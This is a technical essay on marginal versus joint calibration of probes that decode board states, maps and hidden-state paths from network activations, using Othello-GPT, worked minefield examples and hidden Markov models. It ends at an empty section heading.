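# Marginal and joint calibration when decoding board states, maps and hidden-state paths from neural networks

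## What is decoded from a network, and what it means for the result to be calibrated

Decoding means inferring a fact about the situation a neural network's input describes from the numbers inside the network. For example, when a network reads only the moves of a board game, researchers can often work out from its internal numbers which piece stands on which square. They use similar methods to recover the map of a grid, or the sequence of hidden states behind a series of observations. Decoders generally return probabilities, and anyone who relies on them needs them to be calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the statements given a probability of 0.9 should turn out true. Marginal calibration applies to statements about one square, map cell or moment at a time, while joint calibration applies to statements about the complete board, map or path. A decoder can be marginally calibrated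 without being jointly calibrated.

The *activations* of a network, written h, are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. The *latent state*, S, is the state of the world that the input implies but does not show. Its parts S_1 to S_n are the *variables*, which may be board squares, map cells, or the time steps of a path. A *probe* is a small model trained on frozen activations to predict one variable.

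### Othello-GPT and its board

Much of the work on decoding boards uses one network, Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this eight-layer transformer (the architecture behind current language models) to continue transcripts of the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares far from the one played. The training set held 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as lists of the squares played, with no board, colours or rules. The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal in 93.29% of cases before training and 0.01% after.

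To fit the probes, a researcher uses a short program that replays a set of games by the rules and records whether each square is black, white or empty after every move. The researcher also runs the network on the same moves and stores the 512 activations that one chosen layer computes at each move. A linear probe for one square multiplies those activations by a 3×512 table of weights, which gives three scores, one per label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Training adjusts the weights to lower the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the true label, averaged over positions. Sixty-four such probes, one per square, decode the whole board. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) calls this decoder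 "a bag of linear probes".

Li and colleagues found that linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer, while probes with one additional layer of computation got as few as 1.7% wrong. Always answering "empty" gets 47.05% wrong. They concluded that the network holds the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed that the linear probes had done poorly because of the labels. When they replaced black and white with "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player to move, a linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy on 1,000 held-out games.

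Later work has found similar figures. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, trained one linear probe per square on 50,000 games and measured 99.4% on another 10,000. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured 99.37% with each game assigned entirely to either the training or the test set. The studies used different layers, data and splits, so differences of tenths of a percent between them mean little.

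Part of an Othello position can be decoded without the network. Discs never leave the board, so the list of moves shows which squares are occupied and who first played there. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) fitted classifiers to this information alone, without accounting for flips (discs changing colour), and they reached 81% on the mine/yours/empty labels. A linear probe on the activations reached 99% in the same tests. The 18-point gap is evidence that Othello-GPT's activations carry the results of the flips. On the older black/white labels, the linear probe reached only 74%, below the 80% that can be reached without accounting for flips.

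### From single squares to whole boards

The probe for square i gives label c the probability q_i(c | h) when the activations are h. The three probabilities for one square form its *marginal*, the probability distribution of one variable taken alone. A *joint distribution*, q(s | h), gives a probability to every complete board s = (s_1, …, s_64). With three labels per square there are 3^64 boards, about 3.4 × 10^30. At least four-fifths of these boards cannot occur in a game, because the four centre squares are never empty.

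Every joint distribution fixes its marginals. To obtain q_i(c | h), add up q(s | h) over all the boards in which square i has label c. The reverse does not hold: many joint distributions share the same 64 marginals, and whoever wants probabilities for whole boards has to settle on one of them. The *product decoder* multiplies:

q(s | h) = q_1(s_1 | h) × q_2(s_2 | h) × … × q_64(s_64 | h)

Multiplying the squares' marginal probabilities to get a joint probability is correct when the squares are independent given the activations h, meaning that once h is known, learning the true label of one square would not change the probabilities for the others. A *structured decoder* has a joint distribution that can represent dependence between squares. Total correlation measures how far a joint distribution is from the product of its marginals, and it is zero only under independence.

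A decoder can share weights between squares without being structured. Alongside their separate linear probes, which have 98,304 weights in all, Cao and colleagues fitted a tensor product probe, which computes the scores for all squares from one shared set of 56,582 weights. The tensor product probe reached 99.20%, but it still outputs three scores for each square, so a user who reads a whole board from those scores is still multiplying marginals.

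### Calibration of a single square

A probe is calibrated for label c on square i if, for every value v that it outputs,

P(S_i = c, given that q_i(c | h) = v) = v

A looser definition of calibration covers only the label with the highest probability. *Trust, but Verify* (2023) uses this definition when it explains that predictions made with confidence 0.9 should be correct 90% of the time. The definition above covers every label, including the unlikely ones. This matters for boards because a product decoder uses the probability of whichever of the three labels the candidate board has on each square.

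In practice, researchers group the predicted probabilities into bins and compare those in each bin with the observed frequency there. The reliability table below uses invented numbers. Probes A and B each estimate the probability that a square is "mine" for the same 10,000 cases.

| Output of probe A | Cases | Square was "mine" | Observed frequency | Output of probe B for the same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
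| 0.05 | 6,000 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.30 | 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Probe A is calibrated, but Probe B is overconfident because only 70% of the cases to which it gives 0.90 are "mine". If every output above 0.5 counts as a yes, the two probes give identical answers, and both are right in 9,000 cases out of 10,000. Accuracy therefore does not show whether a probe is calibrated, and the Othello figures above are all accuracies. The usual training methods do not guarantee calibration either. Cao and colleagues, for instance, decided when to stop training by validation accuracy, which does not measure how confident the probe is.

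A calibrated forecast can also be uninformative. In the table the square is "mine" in 3,200 of 10,000 cases, so a forecaster who always answers 0.32 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about any particular board. Log loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.28 for probe A, 0.34 for probe B and 0.63 for this base-rate forecaster, so probe B predicts much better than the base rate despite being overconfident. Nanda and colleagues included a similar baseline for Othello, which looks up the most common colour for each square at each move number in 60,000 games, without reading any activations, and is right 61.8% of the time. If it returned the colour frequencies instead, it would be calibrated on new games of the same kind, up to sampling error.

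A calibrated probability need not equal the exact probability. When a calibrated probe outputs 0.7, the exact probabilities average 0.7 over all the positions where it gives that output, but individual ones can differ from 0.7. In Othello, for example, the list of moves determines the board, so each exact probability given the moves is 0 or 1.

Researchers can repair marginal calibration after training. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) studies probes that classify statements as true, false or neither. It treats the probes' raw scores as unsuitable for direct use as probabilities, and converts them to probabilities with a logistic regression fitted on a separate set of statements. On a board, the same repair would correct each square's probabilities separately, and the probability of the whole board would still be computed with the product rule.

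### Where the uncertainty comes from

The *exact posterior* is the correct distribution over latent states given some evidence, computed by Bayes' rule from known generating rules. For a decoder, the evidence can be either the input that the network received, which gives the target p(S | input), or the network's activations, which give p(S | h).

In Othello, the moves determine the board, so p(S | input) is 1 for that board and 0 for every other. Garg therefore sets the best achievable accuracy at 1. Any uncertainty in a decoder's output must come from the network or the decoder.

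Uncertainty about the board could arise inside the network if different move sequences produced the same activations, but for transformers this is close to impossible. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that a transformer with smooth components produces different activations at the last position for different inputs, with probability one over the random starting weights and after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), GPT-2 meets the theorem's conditions. Othello-GPT is a small network of the same general design. The theorem concerns the final layer, but the argument should also apply to the middle layers that board probes read, since the first few blocks of a transformer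 form a smaller transformer. Taken literally, the result makes p(S | h) for Othello as certain as p(S | input), provided that h means the complete activations at unlimited precision.

No practical decoder recovers that much from h. The reconstruction algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues tests candidate inputs one position at a time and needs the activations at every position. Finding an efficient method that uses only the last position is still an open problem. A board probe reads the activations at one position in one layer. A linear probe reduces these to two numbers per square, the independent differences between its three scores, and returns the same probabilities for a square whenever those two numbers are the same. Storing activations at reduced precision can also give distinct inputs identical activations. When a probe on Othello-GPT outputs 0.7, nearly all of the uncertainty comes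 from the readout. In what follows, h in p(S | h) means the activations as the decoder can use them, so S can be uncertain given h even when the moves determine it.

When some information is hidden, even the full input does not determine the state. The set of game states compatible with what one player knows is usually called the *information set*, as in *Efficiently Training Neural Networks for Imperfect Information Games by Sampling Information Sets* (2024). *InfoChess* (2026) describes a chess-like game in which fog covers part of the board. Its agents assign probability 1 to the enemy king's square when the king is visible. When the king is in the fog, they need a distribution over the fogged squares, and one agent learns it with a small transformer that reads the game history. The program Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), also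 has a network that predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see. Both belief networks estimate p(S | input) directly; they are not probes on the activations of a network trained for something else. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) applies probes to a poker transformer, but they classify the rank of a hand, and the paper leaves the study of belief states to future work.

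Uncertainty about the rules, like a hidden piece, can leave more than one board possible. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of games that share the same move names. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line, whereas ordinary Othello flips them all. Many openings are legal in both games but lead to different boards, so p(S | input) gives each board the posterior probability of its game, which follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose both games are equally likely beforehand, players choose uniformly among legal moves, and both games allowed the same number of moves at every turn but one, where ordinary Othello allowed 8 and the variant 10. The weights are then in the ratio 1/8 to 1/10, so the board under ordinary rules has probability 10/18, or about 0.56.

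The two targets are linked by an average over inputs x:

p(S | h) = sum over x of p(x | h) × p(S | x)

If only one input is compatible with what the decoder can read from h, p(S | h) equals p(S | input), and if several are, p(S | h) is a weighted average of their posteriors. On average, p(S | h) cannot be more informative than p(S | input), because the network computes h from the input alone. Garg states this bound for probes in general.

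Another calculation, for a king hidden by fog, shows how p(S | h) and p(S | input) can differ. Suppose the input leaves ten squares equally likely, so that p(S | input) gives each of them 0.1. Suppose also that a decoder can only narrow the king down to twenty squares, those ten and ten more that the input rules out, and gives each 0.05. Over many such positions, this decoder can be perfectly calibrated. It is a sound reading of p(S | h) but a poor match for p(S | input). A second decoder that regularly puts 0.5 on each of two squares in these positions is overconfident, because the input has no evidence that narrows the king down that far.

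Someone who sees only the activations h can trust the decoder's probabilities if they reflect p(S | h). We can test this calibration on held-out positions with known true states, without computing a posterior. To test whether the network preserves everything the input implies about the state, including the right amount of uncertainty, we need the exact posterior p(S | input) for each input. Networks trained on processes with known rules are useful here because the rules let us compute that posterior.

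## Why calibrated squares can give a badly calibrated board

A product decoder treats the squares as independent, so it can give wrong probabilities for whole boards even when every marginal it multiplies is exactly right. A hypothetical minefield with two cells shows how large the error can be.

### Two cells and one mine

Suppose that exactly one of two cells holds a mine, and that the evidence favours neither cell. The exact marginal probability of a mine is then 0.5 for each cell. Probes that output 0.5 for both cells are calibrated, and no further training could improve them. The product decoder multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 for every board:

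| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Correct probability | Product decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| mine | clear | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| clear | mine | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| mine | mine | 0 | 0.25 |
| clear | clear | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of the product decoder's probability is on boards that cannot occur. Over 1,000 such fields, it predicts about 250 with two mines and about 250 with no mine, but the true number is zero in both cases. Checking one cell at a time will not reveal this error, because each cell holds a mine in about 500 of the fields, as the decoder predicts.

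*How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov et al., 2026) describes the same problem in masked diffusion language models, which fill in several missing words at once by drawing each word from its own marginal. If the two missing words should be "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability, half of the draws are "New Angeles" or "Los York". Each word would have the same marginal if the words were independent and all four combinations were acceptable, so no method that uses only the marginals can distinguish the two cases.

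Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*, measured the effect on binary sequences with known generating rules. Each sequence consisted of eight-bit blocks, and one bit in each block recorded whether the sum of the other seven was odd. The researchers computed each bit's exact marginal from the rules and drew the bits independently. When the parity rule had almost no exceptions, close to 50% of the sampled blocks broke it. Training errors cannot explain this, because the marginals did not come from a trained model.

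### How much the multiplication loses

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution q is from the correct distribution p. It is the average of log [p(s) / q(s)] over states s drawn from p, in bits if the logarithm is base 2, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A decoder's average joint log loss exceeds the lowest attainable value by this divergence, so joint log loss is a natural score for comparing decoders.

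Let p be the correct distribution over boards given the activations, p_i its marginal for square i, and q_i the probe's marginal for that square. For the product decoder, the quantity to average is

log [ p(s) / (q_1(s_1) × … × q_n(s_n)) ]

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by p_1(s_1) × … × p_n(s_n) changes nothing, but it lets the logarithm split into two parts:

log [ p(s) / (p_1(s_1) × … × p_n(s_n)) ] + sum over i of log [ p_i(s_i) / q_i(s_i) ]

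The average of the part before the plus sign is the total correlation of p, written TC(p). Each logarithm in the sum depends on only one square, so its average is the divergence between the two marginals for that square. The result is

KL(p ‖ q_1 × … × q_n) = sum over i of KL(p_i ‖ q_i) + TC(p)

Better probes can reduce the sum to zero, but not the total correlation, which doesn't depend on the q_i. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Learning of Non-Autoregressive Transformers* that, for text models that generate all the words of a sentence in parallel, the divergence is never smaller than the total correlation and equals it when the marginals are exact. Calibrated marginals are not always exact, so the divergence of a calibrated product decoder may be larger than this minimum.

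Total correlation also equals the sum of the squares' separate entropies minus the entropy of the whole board, where entropy is the average negative log probability. In the minefield, each cell has an entropy of 1 bit. The board also has an entropy of 1 bit because it has two equally likely states, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Since the marginals are exact, this is the product decoder's entire loss.

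Changing the marginals can reduce the share of impossible boards, but it increases the loss. If the probes output 0.9 for one cell and 0.1 for the other, the product's probability of an impossible board falls from 0.5 to 0.18, but each marginal adds an error of 0.74 bits, and the total loss rises from 1 bit to 2.47. Huang and colleagues found a similar conflict in machine translation. One training method improved the translations but raised the model's perplexity to about ten times that of a model trained for likelihood. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the reference translations.

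The loss can grow with the size of the board. *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling* (2026) restates Watanabe's 1960 result that the total correlation of two groups of variables together is the sum of their separate total correlations plus the information that one group provides about the other. Adding squares therefore never lowers the total correlation. For example, 32 independent copies of the two-cell minefield make a field of 64 cells with a loss of 32 bits. The product decoder gives the possible boards a total probability of 2^−32, about one in four billion, although all 64 marginals are exact.

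A product of exact marginals gives the possible boards a combined probability of at least 2^−TC, where TC is the total correlation in bits, because an average of logarithms cannot exceed the logarithm of the average. The product decoder therefore rarely produces impossible boards when total correlation is small. It may also produce none when total correlation is large, since squares can depend strongly on one another while every combination remains possible.

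The KL divergence is also a poor measure of how implausible the product's boards are. In Zhang and colleagues' parity test, it stayed between about 11 and 13 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) no matter how rare exceptions to the rule were. The reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), averages over states drawn from the product instead of the correct distribution. In the same test, it exceeded 70 nats when exceptions had a probability of 10^−8. In the minefield it is infinite, because the product gives positive probability to boards whose correct probability is zero.

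The marginals set an upper limit on the total correlation, which is the sum of the separate entropies minus the largest of them. Asadov and colleagues estimated how close real text comes to this limit, using blocks of four adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words) in four masked diffusion language models. In three of the models, where the limit was above 1 bit, the median total correlation was about half the limit. For these models, the best prediction of total correlation from the marginals alone was typically off by 0.74 to 1.17 bits. The marginals therefore gave a useful rough guess for text, but a board has different rules and need not come as close to the limit.

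### The same result for weather forecasts

*Copula Calibration* (Ziegel and Gneiting, 2013) studies this problem for forecasts of several continuous quantities by separating a joint forecast into its marginals and its copula. The copula is the joint distribution of the variables after each value is replaced by its percentile in that variable's own distribution, so it describes only how the variables depend on one another. Ziegel and Gneiting show that when every marginal forecast is calibrated, their measure of joint calibration depends only on the copulas of the forecast and the outcomes, so marginal calibration does not imply joint calibration.

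They tested this on 19,282 wind forecasts made 48 hours ahead for the North American Pacific Northwest in 2008. Wind has two components, one for each horizontal direction. Both forecasts used a joint normal distribution for the components, but one used an estimated correlation between them and the other set the correlation to zero. Any check on a single component gives identical results for both forecasts, since their marginals are the same. The joint check showed that the forecast with zero correlation was worse calibrated.

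The discs on a board have labels instead of continuous values, so their joint distribution does not have a unique copula. But the two-cell minefield establishes the same conclusion for labels without using copulas. *Calibrated Multivariate Distributional Regression with Pre-Rank Regularization* (Laajil, Zhalieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models predict several quantities, researchers still mostly check calibration one variable at a time. It illustrates the risk with a model that passes every single-variable check but fails a check of the dependence between variables.

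The term "marginal calibration" has another meaning in this literature. *Marginally-calibrated deep distributional regression* (Klein, Nott and Smith, 2019) uses it to mean that the predicted distributions, averaged over all cases, match the overall distribution of outcomes. This condition is weaker than the calibration of single squares discussed here, because an overconfident probe can meet it if its overestimates and underestimates cancel.

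### What per-square accuracy leaves open

Suppose a decoder labels 64 squares and gets each one wrong 1% of the time. If its errors are independent, its whole-board accuracy is 0.99^64, or 52.6%. Without independence, its whole-board accuracy can be anywhere from 36% to 99%.

The upper limit is 99% because the whole board cannot be right more often than any one of its squares. For the lower limit, note that a board is wrong when at least one square is wrong. The probability of this is at most the sum of the 64 separate error probabilities, which is 64%, so the board is right at least 36% of the time. Both limits are attainable. Whole-board accuracy is 99% if all the errors fall on the same 1% of positions. It is 36% if no position has more than one error, because the errors then affect 64% of positions. For error rates e_1 to e_n, the general limits are

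max(0, 1 − (e_1 + … + e_n)) ≤ whole-board accuracy ≤ 1 − (largest e_i)

Published per-square accuracies for board probes are consistent with a wide range of whole-board accuracies. Garg's linear probe on Othello-GPT was right on 98.6% of squares. This allows a whole-board accuracy anywhere from 10.4% to 98.6%, and it would be 40.6% if errors on different squares were independent. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) reports that its best linear probe, on a network trained to play chess, was right on 99.6% of squares. This allows a whole-board accuracy from 74.4% to 99.6%, or 77.4% if errors were independent.

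*Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021) and *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition* (2026) each report both kinds of accuracy for a program that reads chess positions from images. These programs do not decode activations, but the arithmetic is the same. In the table, the limits and the figures for independence are calculated from the published error rates.

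| Program and images | Squares wrong | Lower limit | Under independence | Upper limit | Measured whole-board accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wölflein and Arandjelović, training images | 0.42% | 73.1% | 76.4% | 99.6% | 94.8% |
| Wölflein and Arandjelović, test images | 0.23% | 85.3% | 86.3% | 99.8% | 93.9% |
| *R-CNN-Based Chess Position Recognition*, test images | 0.43% | 72.5% | 75.9% | 99.6% | 76.6% |

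Wölflein and Arandjelović's program misread 0.42% of squares in its training images, almost the same rate as the other program on its test images. However, it read 94.8% of those boards perfectly, while the other program read only 76.6% of its test boards perfectly. Nearly equal square accuracies can therefore come with very different whole-board accuracies, although comparing training images with test images does not show which program is better.

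The published percentages also show how the errors were distributed. Wölflein and Arandjelović's program got exactly one square wrong on 4.4% of the training images. Its remaining errors were on only 0.9% of the images, an average of about 26 wrong squares each. The program has to find the corners of the board and failed on 0.4% of the training images, which may account for many of these cases. The other program made exactly one error on 19.9% of its boards, which the paper links to a tendency to detect extra pawns.

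A researcher can avoid the ambiguity by counting perfect boards directly. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark for tracking chess positions from lists of moves, uses 75 labels for the complete state, including the pieces, castling rights and move counters. Its main score is the percentage of states with all 75 labels correct. With 1% error on each label, that score could be anywhere from 25% to 99%, by the same calculation as before.

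### Whether the product is too low or too high

The same ranges apply to calibration. Suppose that the probes for 64 squares always give their preferred label a probability of 0.99 and that each of these labels is right 99% of the time, so every probe is calibrated for its preferred label. The product decoder then gives the board made of the preferred labels a probability of 0.526 for every position. If the errors all occur in the same positions, that board is right 99% of the time, and the product is much too low. Errors can cluster in this way when some positions are harder to decode than others. If no two errors occur in the same position, the board is right only 36% of the time, and the product is too high.

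In the two-cell minefield, the product of the cell probabilities is 0.25 for every board, which is too low for some boards and too high for others. The answer "mine, clear" is right half the time, because its errors occur together: it is either right about both cells or wrong about both. The answer "mine, mine" always gets exactly one cell wrong, so its errors never occur together and the full board is never right.

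For the number of pieces or mines on a board, the product decoder gets the average right, since the expected count is the sum of the marginal probabilities whether or not the squares are independent. The spread can be wrong. Let X_i be 1 if square i is occupied and 0 if it is empty. The variance of the count is

Var(X_1 + … + X_n) = sum over i of Var(X_i) + 2 × (sum over pairs i < j of Cov(X_i, X_j))

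The covariance of two squares is positive when they tend to be occupied together, and negative when one being occupied makes the other less likely to be occupied. The product decoder sets every covariance to zero, so its distribution of counts is too wide when the true covariances have a negative sum and too narrow when they have a positive sum.

The minefield always has exactly one mine, so the variance of the mine count is zero. The product decoder gives the count a variance of 0.5, with a probability of 0.25 for no mines and 0.25 for two. Suppose instead that the cells either both hold a mine or are both clear, with equal probability. The marginals are still 0.5, so the product decoder gives the same distribution of counts, but this is now too narrow because the true variance is 1. The total correlation is 1 bit under both rules, so it does not indicate whether a decoder's distribution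 of counts is too wide or too narrow.

Weak dependence between cells can have a large effect on counts. In a larger field, exactly 10 mines are placed at random among 64 cells, so each cell has a mine with probability 10/64. The product decoder multiplies these marginals, which gives a mine count with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2.9. It assigns only 13.6% of its probability to boards with 10 mines and the other 86.4% to impossible boards. The total correlation is 2.9 bits for the whole field, or less than 0.05 bits per cell.

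### When multiplying is good enough

The answer to a question about a single square, such as whether d4 holds a black disc, depends only on that square's marginal. Dependence between squares also has no effect on the expected number of pieces. The product decoder is sufficient for users who need only answers of this kind.

Multiplying is also safe when nearly every square is certain. If at most one square is uncertain, the total correlation is zero, as Asadov and colleagues point out. If several are uncertain, the expected number of errors across the board must be well below one for multiplying to be safe. If each of the 64 squares has two possible labels and an error rate of 0.01%, whole-board accuracy must lie between 99.36% and 99.99%, and the total correlation cannot exceed 0.09 bits. At an error rate of 1% per square, that limit rises to 5.1 bits. Even at 0.01%, the product can be badly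 wrong about rare combinations. It assigns a probability of 10^−8 to simultaneous errors on two particular squares, while the true probability can be as high as 10^−4.

If the uncertain squares are independent given the activations, the product of their exact marginals is the correct joint distribution, however many squares there are. Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a nearly independent case in text generation in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They found that the tokens a large language model most often filled in together were line breaks, punctuation and other formatting. They argue that the total correlation of such groups is near zero because the earlier text already determines each token. For instance, the first line of a loop in a program determines both the line break and the indentation that follow it.

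Even when cells are independent given the activations, multiplying calibrated but inexact marginals can give a miscalibrated joint distribution. Suppose two such cells both have an exact mine probability of 0.9 in half of the positions and 0.1 in the other half. Probes that cannot distinguish the two kinds of position always output 0.5 for each cell, and they are calibrated. The product decoder then gives two mines a probability of 0.25, but two mines occur in 41% of positions, the average of 0.9² and 0.1².

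## Choosing a test case whose correct joint answer is known

A low score for whole boards does not show where a decoder went wrong. If the squares are dependent given the input, the network or the decoder may have lost that dependence. If the squares are independent given the input, the marginals are wrong. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs inputs for which the exact posterior p(S | input) is available.

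### Three places where dependence can be lost

A variation on the two-cell minefield shows what the exact posterior adds. Each cell again holds a mine with probability 0.5. In one version the cells are independent. In another, the input contains the clue "exactly one mine" for half of the fields and "none or two" for the other half. Either clue leaves both marginals at 0.5 but rules out two of the four boards. The table gives the calculated average joint log loss, in bits, for three situations.

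| Situation | Exact posterior given the input | Best possible decoder of the activations | Product decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence contains no dependence | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The network does not keep the clue | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The decoder discards the clue | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The product decoder gives every board a probability of 0.25 in all three situations, so its loss is the same in each. If the network does not keep the clue, the activations are the same for both clues, and p(S | h) is the average of the two posteriors, which is also 0.25 for every board. The product decoder is then jointly calibrated, and a calibration test on held-out fields would not reveal that the network had lost the clue.

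The gap between the exact posterior's loss and the product decoder's loss shows whether the evidence contains any dependence. A structured decoder that reads only the activations can help show whether the network kept that dependence. If its loss is close to 1 bit, the network kept the clue. If its loss stays at 2 bits, the network may have lost the clue, but the decoder may also be too simple or have had too few training examples. These decoder problems are hard to rule out because the result of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the activations almost always retain the clue in some form, even if no practical decoder can use it.

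### Four kinds of test case

| Test case | Correct answer given the input | Cost as the state grows | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board fixed by the moves | One board, found by replaying the moves | Grows with the number of moves | Errors that occur together; wrong confidence in whole boards |
| Game with hidden pieces or cards | Bayes' rule applied to every possible deal | Grows with the number of deals | Probability on impossible deals; beliefs that ignore the play |
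| Small map | Bayes' rule applied to every possible map | Doubles with each two-valued cell | Impossible maps; wrong distributions of counts |
| Sequence from a known hidden Markov model | A posterior updated one step at a time | Grows with the length and the square of the number of states | Lost dependence between parts of the state or between time steps |

A board game without hidden information is the easiest test case, because the program that labels positions for the probes also supplies the exact posterior. Each input allows only one board, so the total correlation of that posterior is always zero. Tests on Othello and chess can therefore show that a decoder's whole-board probabilities are wrong, but not whether a network preserves dependence between squares when its input implies it.

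The mixtures of rules that Chawla and colleagues used would create such dependence with little extra work. If two games are still possible and their boards differ on k squares, any one of those squares determines the others, so the total correlation is k − 1 times the entropy of the choice of game. With the odds of 10 to 8 calculated earlier and three differing squares, the total correlation is 1.98 bits.

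In a card game, the posterior probability of a deal is proportional to its prior probability times the probability that players with those cards would have acted as they did. Calculating it requires the players' strategies, and the number of possible deals grows quickly with the number of opponents. In six-player Texas Hold'em, if a player sees only their own two cards, one opponent could hold any of 1,225 hands, but all five together could hold about 1.2 × 10^15 combinations. The opponents' hands are dependent even before anyone bets, because no two players can hold the same card. Multiplying the five exact marginals puts 58% of the probability on deals in which some card appears more than once.

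A network trained to predict a game has a reason to track what is hidden. As *Emergent World Beliefs* shows for poker, if the players' strategies are fixed, the probability of any future event F is a weighted average over complete hidden states:

P(F | input) = sum over s of p(s | input) × P(F | s)

Accurate prediction requires only the parts of the posterior that affect the predictions, so the network may not represent dependence that never changes them. The poker transformer in that study has 87 million parameters and was trained on more than two million simulated six-player hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand with about 80% accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached about 98%. The visible cards determine the rank, so these results do not show how the network represents uncertainty.

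Another probe estimated equity, a player's chance of winning, while the other players' cards were masked. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those from simulations. This is some evidence that the activations reflect the strength of a hand under uncertainty, but equity is a single number, and very different posteriors over the opponents' hands can give the same equity. The study did not calculate the correct posterior, which would have been hard even for these simulated players, because they acted on noisy estimates of equity and had randomly drawn tendencies to raise, bluff and call. A purpose-built game could avoid this difficulty. If three players each receive one card from a deck of six, there are only 120 deals, and the designer can fix the probability of every action. For larger games such as Hanabi and Stratego, researchers have to learn approximate posteriors, which are discussed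 below with structured decoders.

For a small map, a computer can list every possibility, multiply each map's prior probability by the probability of the evidence given that map, and divide each product by their total. With two values per cell, a 4×4 map has 65,536 possibilities, a 5×5 map about 34 million and a 6×6 map about 69 billion. If each clue links only cells in neighbouring rows, the calculation can proceed row by row, and its running time then grows exponentially with the map's width but not with its height. The cells can depend on each other strongly and in varied ways, because a single clue, such as a count of the mines around a square or a range reading that ends at the first obstacle, constrains several cells together.

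A *hidden Markov model* generates a sequence from a hidden state. At each step, the state changes according to fixed probabilities and produces a visible symbol. Updating the posterior after a symbol means multiplying the current probabilities by a table for that symbol and rescaling them to add up to 1. With K states, this takes about K² multiplications per step, even though a sequence of T steps has K^T possible paths. But K grows exponentially with the number of parts in the state. Five parts with three values each give 243 combined states and about 59,000 multiplications per step, while ten such parts need about 3.5 billion.

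### Joint and factored representations

Experiments on such multi-part processes have come closest to testing whether networks preserve dependence between the parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by five parts running in parallel. Three parts were hidden Markov models with three states each. The other two had no finite set of hidden states, but a vector of three numbers summarised everything their past implied about their future. At each step every part produced a symbol, and a single token stood for all five symbols together. There were 432 possible tokens, and nothing in the training data indicated that a token had components.

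A network could store what it infers about the parts in two ways. A *joint representation* has one number for each of the 3^5 = 243 combinations, of which 242 are free because the total is fixed. A *factored representation* has a separate vector for each part, with two free numbers per part, ten in all. The factored representation contains the marginals but no information about dependence between the parts.

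A factored representation loses nothing if the parts start out independent and the effect of each token splits into one factor per part. For two parts, let b_1 and b_2 be the current posteriors. Let T_1(s_1 → s_1′, x) be the probability that part 1 moves from state s_1 to s_1′ and produces its share of token x, and define T_2 in the same way. The posterior after token x is then proportional to

[sum over s_1 of b_1(s_1) × T_1(s_1 → s_1′, x)] × [sum over s_2 of b_2(s_2) × T_2(s_2 → s_2′, x)]

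This is again a product, so the parts stay independent given the tokens, however long the sequence.

Shai and colleagues tested which representation the networks had learned by counting the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the final layer's activations. A factored representation should need 10 dimensions and a joint one 135. When the parts were independent, the trained network needed 11, compared with about 100 before training. This network's activations had only 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, but networks with 480 gave similar results. Simple recurrent networks also came closer to the factored prediction than to the joint one, though less clearly as they grew wider.

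In another experiment, the parts formed a chain in which each part's behaviour depended on the output of the parts before it. The count still fell to 10. The parts influence one another only through outputs that are visible in the tokens, so their hidden states remain independent given the tokens. Interaction between the parts of a system therefore does not guarantee a dependent posterior, and a structured decoder tested on this chain would have nothing to gain.

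Shai and colleagues produced a dependent posterior by adding noise: each token had probability ε of being replaced with a random one. A genuine token carries information about all five parts and a random one carries none, but the input does not mark which tokens are random. The posterior is therefore a weighted average of products, which is generally not a product. The researchers tried eight noise levels from 0 to 0.5. At every level, the activations first shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when ε was 0.05 or below, but when ε was 0.1 or above they later spread into more dimensions as the loss fell further.

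In these experiments, a network early in training discarded dependence that its input contained. An undertrained network may not yet represent the dependence, so a test of joint decoding should report how close the network's prediction loss is to the best attainable value. The evidence is indirect, however, because Shai and colleagues fitted their linear readouts to each part's vector separately and did not decode a joint distribution. The count of dimensions also excludes the last 5% of the variance, where some information about dependence could remain.

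### Dependence that comes from missing evidence

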